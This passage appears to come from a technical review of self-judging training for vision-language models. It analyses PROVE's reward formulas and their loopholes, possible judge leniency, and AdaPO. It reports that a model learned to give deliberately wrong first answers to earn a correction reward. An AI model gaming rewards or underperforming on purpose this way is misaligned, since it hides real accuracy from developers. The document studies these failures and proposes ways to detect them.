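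PROVE is the only one of these four methods whose main training uses the model's own verdicts as rewards. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) gives one model, Qwen3.5-2B, three roles. The Mutator receives a picture with an accurate caption and changes one object, attribute, count or relation in the caption. The Verifier decides whether the new caption fits the picture and explains why. The Repairer uses this feedback to correct the caption, and the Verifier judges the result. The data consists of 48,000 captioned images.

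If y₁ is the verdict on the changed caption and y₂ the verdict on the repaired one, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{Mutator}} = [y_1 = 1] + 0.5\,[y_2 = 0] - 0.3\,C_M, \qquad r_{\text{Repairer}} = 0.8\,[y_2 = 1] + 0.7\,[y_1 \neq y_2] - 0.3\,C_R$$

A bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. C_M and C_R penalize changing too much text. The Mutator's reward is therefore highest when the Verifier misses an error, and the Repairer's is highest when the Verifier rejects the changed caption and then accepts the repair.

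Take the accurate caption "A cat sleeps on a chair. A bowl stands on the table." The Mutator changes "bowl" to "cup":

| What happens next | Mutator's reward | Repairer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The Verifier rejects "cup", then accepts the repair "bowl" | −0.05 | 1.48 |
| The Verifier rejects "cup", then accepts the false repair "vase" | −0.05 | 1.48 |
| The Verifier accepts "cup", and the Repairer changes nothing | 0.95 | 0.80 |

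A correct repair and a false one can earn the same reward because the formula doesn't compare the repair with the original caption. The Mutator could also change "bowl" to "dish", which leaves the caption true, and earn 0.95 when the Verifier rightly accepts it. Neither formula rewards the Verifier for being right, so it improves only because it shares weights with the other two roles.

Despite these loopholes, an audit with outside labels suggests that the model really did improve:

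| Share of cases, % | Before training | After PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Mutator's change makes the caption false and affects nothing else | 82.4 | 92.1 |
| Verifier's verdict is correct | 71.5 | 84.7 |
| Repair is accurate and minimal | 55.2 | 73.4 |
| All steps are correct | 40.8 | 64.2 |
| Verifier is correct on a fixed set of captions | 75.8 | 83.6 |

The fixed set is the best evidence of better judgement, because the other rows depend partly on which changes and repairs the model makes.

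Huang and colleagues also compared PROVE with other ways of training the same model on the same images. The scores are averages over four benchmarks that test whether a model can tell apart captions with small differences in meaning:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| Errors generated once and reused | 85.0 |
| PROVE with a frozen Verifier | 85.1 |
| Model's own verdicts, without repairs | 85.7 |
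| Verdicts from a larger outside model | 86.3 |
| PROVE | 86.9 |

Letting the judge change during training gave a result 1.7 points higher than freezing it. The lead over the larger outside model is only 0.6 points, and it is uncertain because three repeated PROVE runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. PROVE also took 88 GPU-hours, compared with 73. The same method improved Qwen3.5-4B by 3.6 points and InternVL3-2B by 3.2.

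The model didn't improve on every test of judgement. On ViVerBench, a benchmark introduced with another visual verifier, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 points over the three runs. When the researchers left one type of change out of training, the model kept only about half of its gain on that type, so a judge trained this way may be weaker on errors that the Mutator never makes.

PROVE also can't be relied on to remove errors of perception. If the model can't tell a vase from a cup, the Mutator can change "vase" to "cup", the Verifier will accept the change, and no part of the reward will mark it as a mistake for the Repairer to fix. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared Verifier can reinforce its own perceptual mistakes.

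The four methods differ in how their verdicts affect training:

| Method | Where the right verdicts come from | What the judge's verdicts reward |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | GPT-4o, GPT-4V and people | answers by a separate model |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | supplied examples of judgement | nothing during critic training |
| PhyCritic | known answers, checked by GPT-4o | answers by a separate model, after critic training |
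| PROVE | no labelled verdicts; the starting captions are accurate | the same model's changes and repairs |

### A model that learned to make mistakes first

Even when answers are checked accurately, a badly designed reward can teach a model bad behaviour. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer a question, evaluate its answer and correct it if necessary, with rewards based on known answers. In one experiment, a wrong answer followed by a right one received a higher reward than two right answers. The model learned to give a wrong answer first and then correct it, and its first-answer accuracy collapsed. The paper plots the collapse but gives no number for it.

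If a correction earns 1.5 and two right answers earn 1, a model that knows the answer gains 0.5 by deliberately answering wrong first. Its final answer is still right, so a developer who tracks only final accuracy could miss the problem. Reversing the preference for corrections led the model to mostly keep its first answer, and its final accuracy was hardly better than its first.

The researchers' method, AdaPO, changes the rewards for each question according to how often the model's first answers are wrong. The threshold is an error rate of 0.6. Below it, two right answers earn more than a correction, and above it, the correction earns more. The table uses the constants implied by the paper's illustration:

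| First answer → second answer | Reward at an error rate of 0.5 | Reward at an error rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| right → right | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| wrong → right | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| right → wrong | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| wrong → wrong | −1.25 | −1.45 |

On hard questions, this still rewards deliberate mistakes, and those mistakes would keep the measured error rate high. AdaPO therefore adds a second safeguard. When a correction earns more than two right answers, AdaPO strengthens the penalty that keeps first answers close to the reference model's. Once two right answers earn more, it strengthens the penalty on second answers instead, so that the model doesn't just learn to repeat itself.

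| Training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | First answer, average over eight benchmarks | After self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| SCoRe, which trains in two fixed stages | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| AdaPO | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| AdaPO without adaptive rewards | 55.1 | 53.8 |
| AdaPO without the adaptive penalty | 56.2 | 58.6 |

The adaptive rewards account for most of the benefit. Without them, self-evaluation made the answers worse again. Removing the adaptive penalty lowered scores by 1.4 points on first answers and 1.6 on final ones, but did not cause a collapse. Wang and colleagues relied on an answer key throughout, so AdaPO doesn't show how to stabilise rewards that a model gives itself. A self-critic could have the same incentive problem in addition to its own errors. PROVE, for instance, rewards the Repairer with 0.7 whenever the verdict changes, even from acceptance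 to rejection.

### Warning signs during training

A self-score can rise because the outputs improve or because the judge becomes more lenient. A self-score that keeps rising while an independent measure of hallucination stays flat is a warning sign of leniency. PROVE's training record comes close to this pattern, with POPE as the independent measure. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the model's own Verifier accepts, and the caption tests are the same four benchmarks as before.

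| Training step | Pass rate, % | Caption tests | POPE (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| 150 | 39.3 | 84.1 | not reported |
| 300 | 43.2 | 85.1 | not reported |
| 450 | 46.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| 600 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| 750 | 63.3 | 86.9 | 89.7 |

The pass rate rose by 27 points while the POPE score didn't change. This alone doesn't show that the judge became lenient, since results on the caption tests and the outside audit improved, and POPE may measure a skill that training didn't affect. The timing of the gains is more worrying. Up to step 450, the pass rate rose by 10 points and the caption scores by 2.8. After that, the pass rate rose by another 17 points but the caption scores by only 0.9. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the two, which hides this slowdown. They suggest that the Repairer had begun to exhaust the four types of change,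 but growing leniency would look similar, and the audit can't rule it out because it compares only the initial and trained models.

Earlier experiments suggest further signs, such as the falling hallucination score in SR-MCR's self-rating test, the temporary loss of agreement with an exact check in He and colleagues' puzzles, and the shrinking gap between preferred and rejected scores before CSR's plateau. When a model gets a second attempt, first-answer accuracy should be plotted separately, because final accuracy can stay high while the model deliberately gets the first answer wrong.

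The most direct check is to test the judge at regular intervals on a fixed set of wrong captions. If the share it accepts climbs from 30% towards 80%, the accepted training data is losing most of its advantage over unfiltered data. The set should include hallucinations from the model's own output, identified by people or by comparison with object labels. A judge that rejects a caption in which someone has changed an orange uniform to green may still accept one in which the model itself called a vase a cup.
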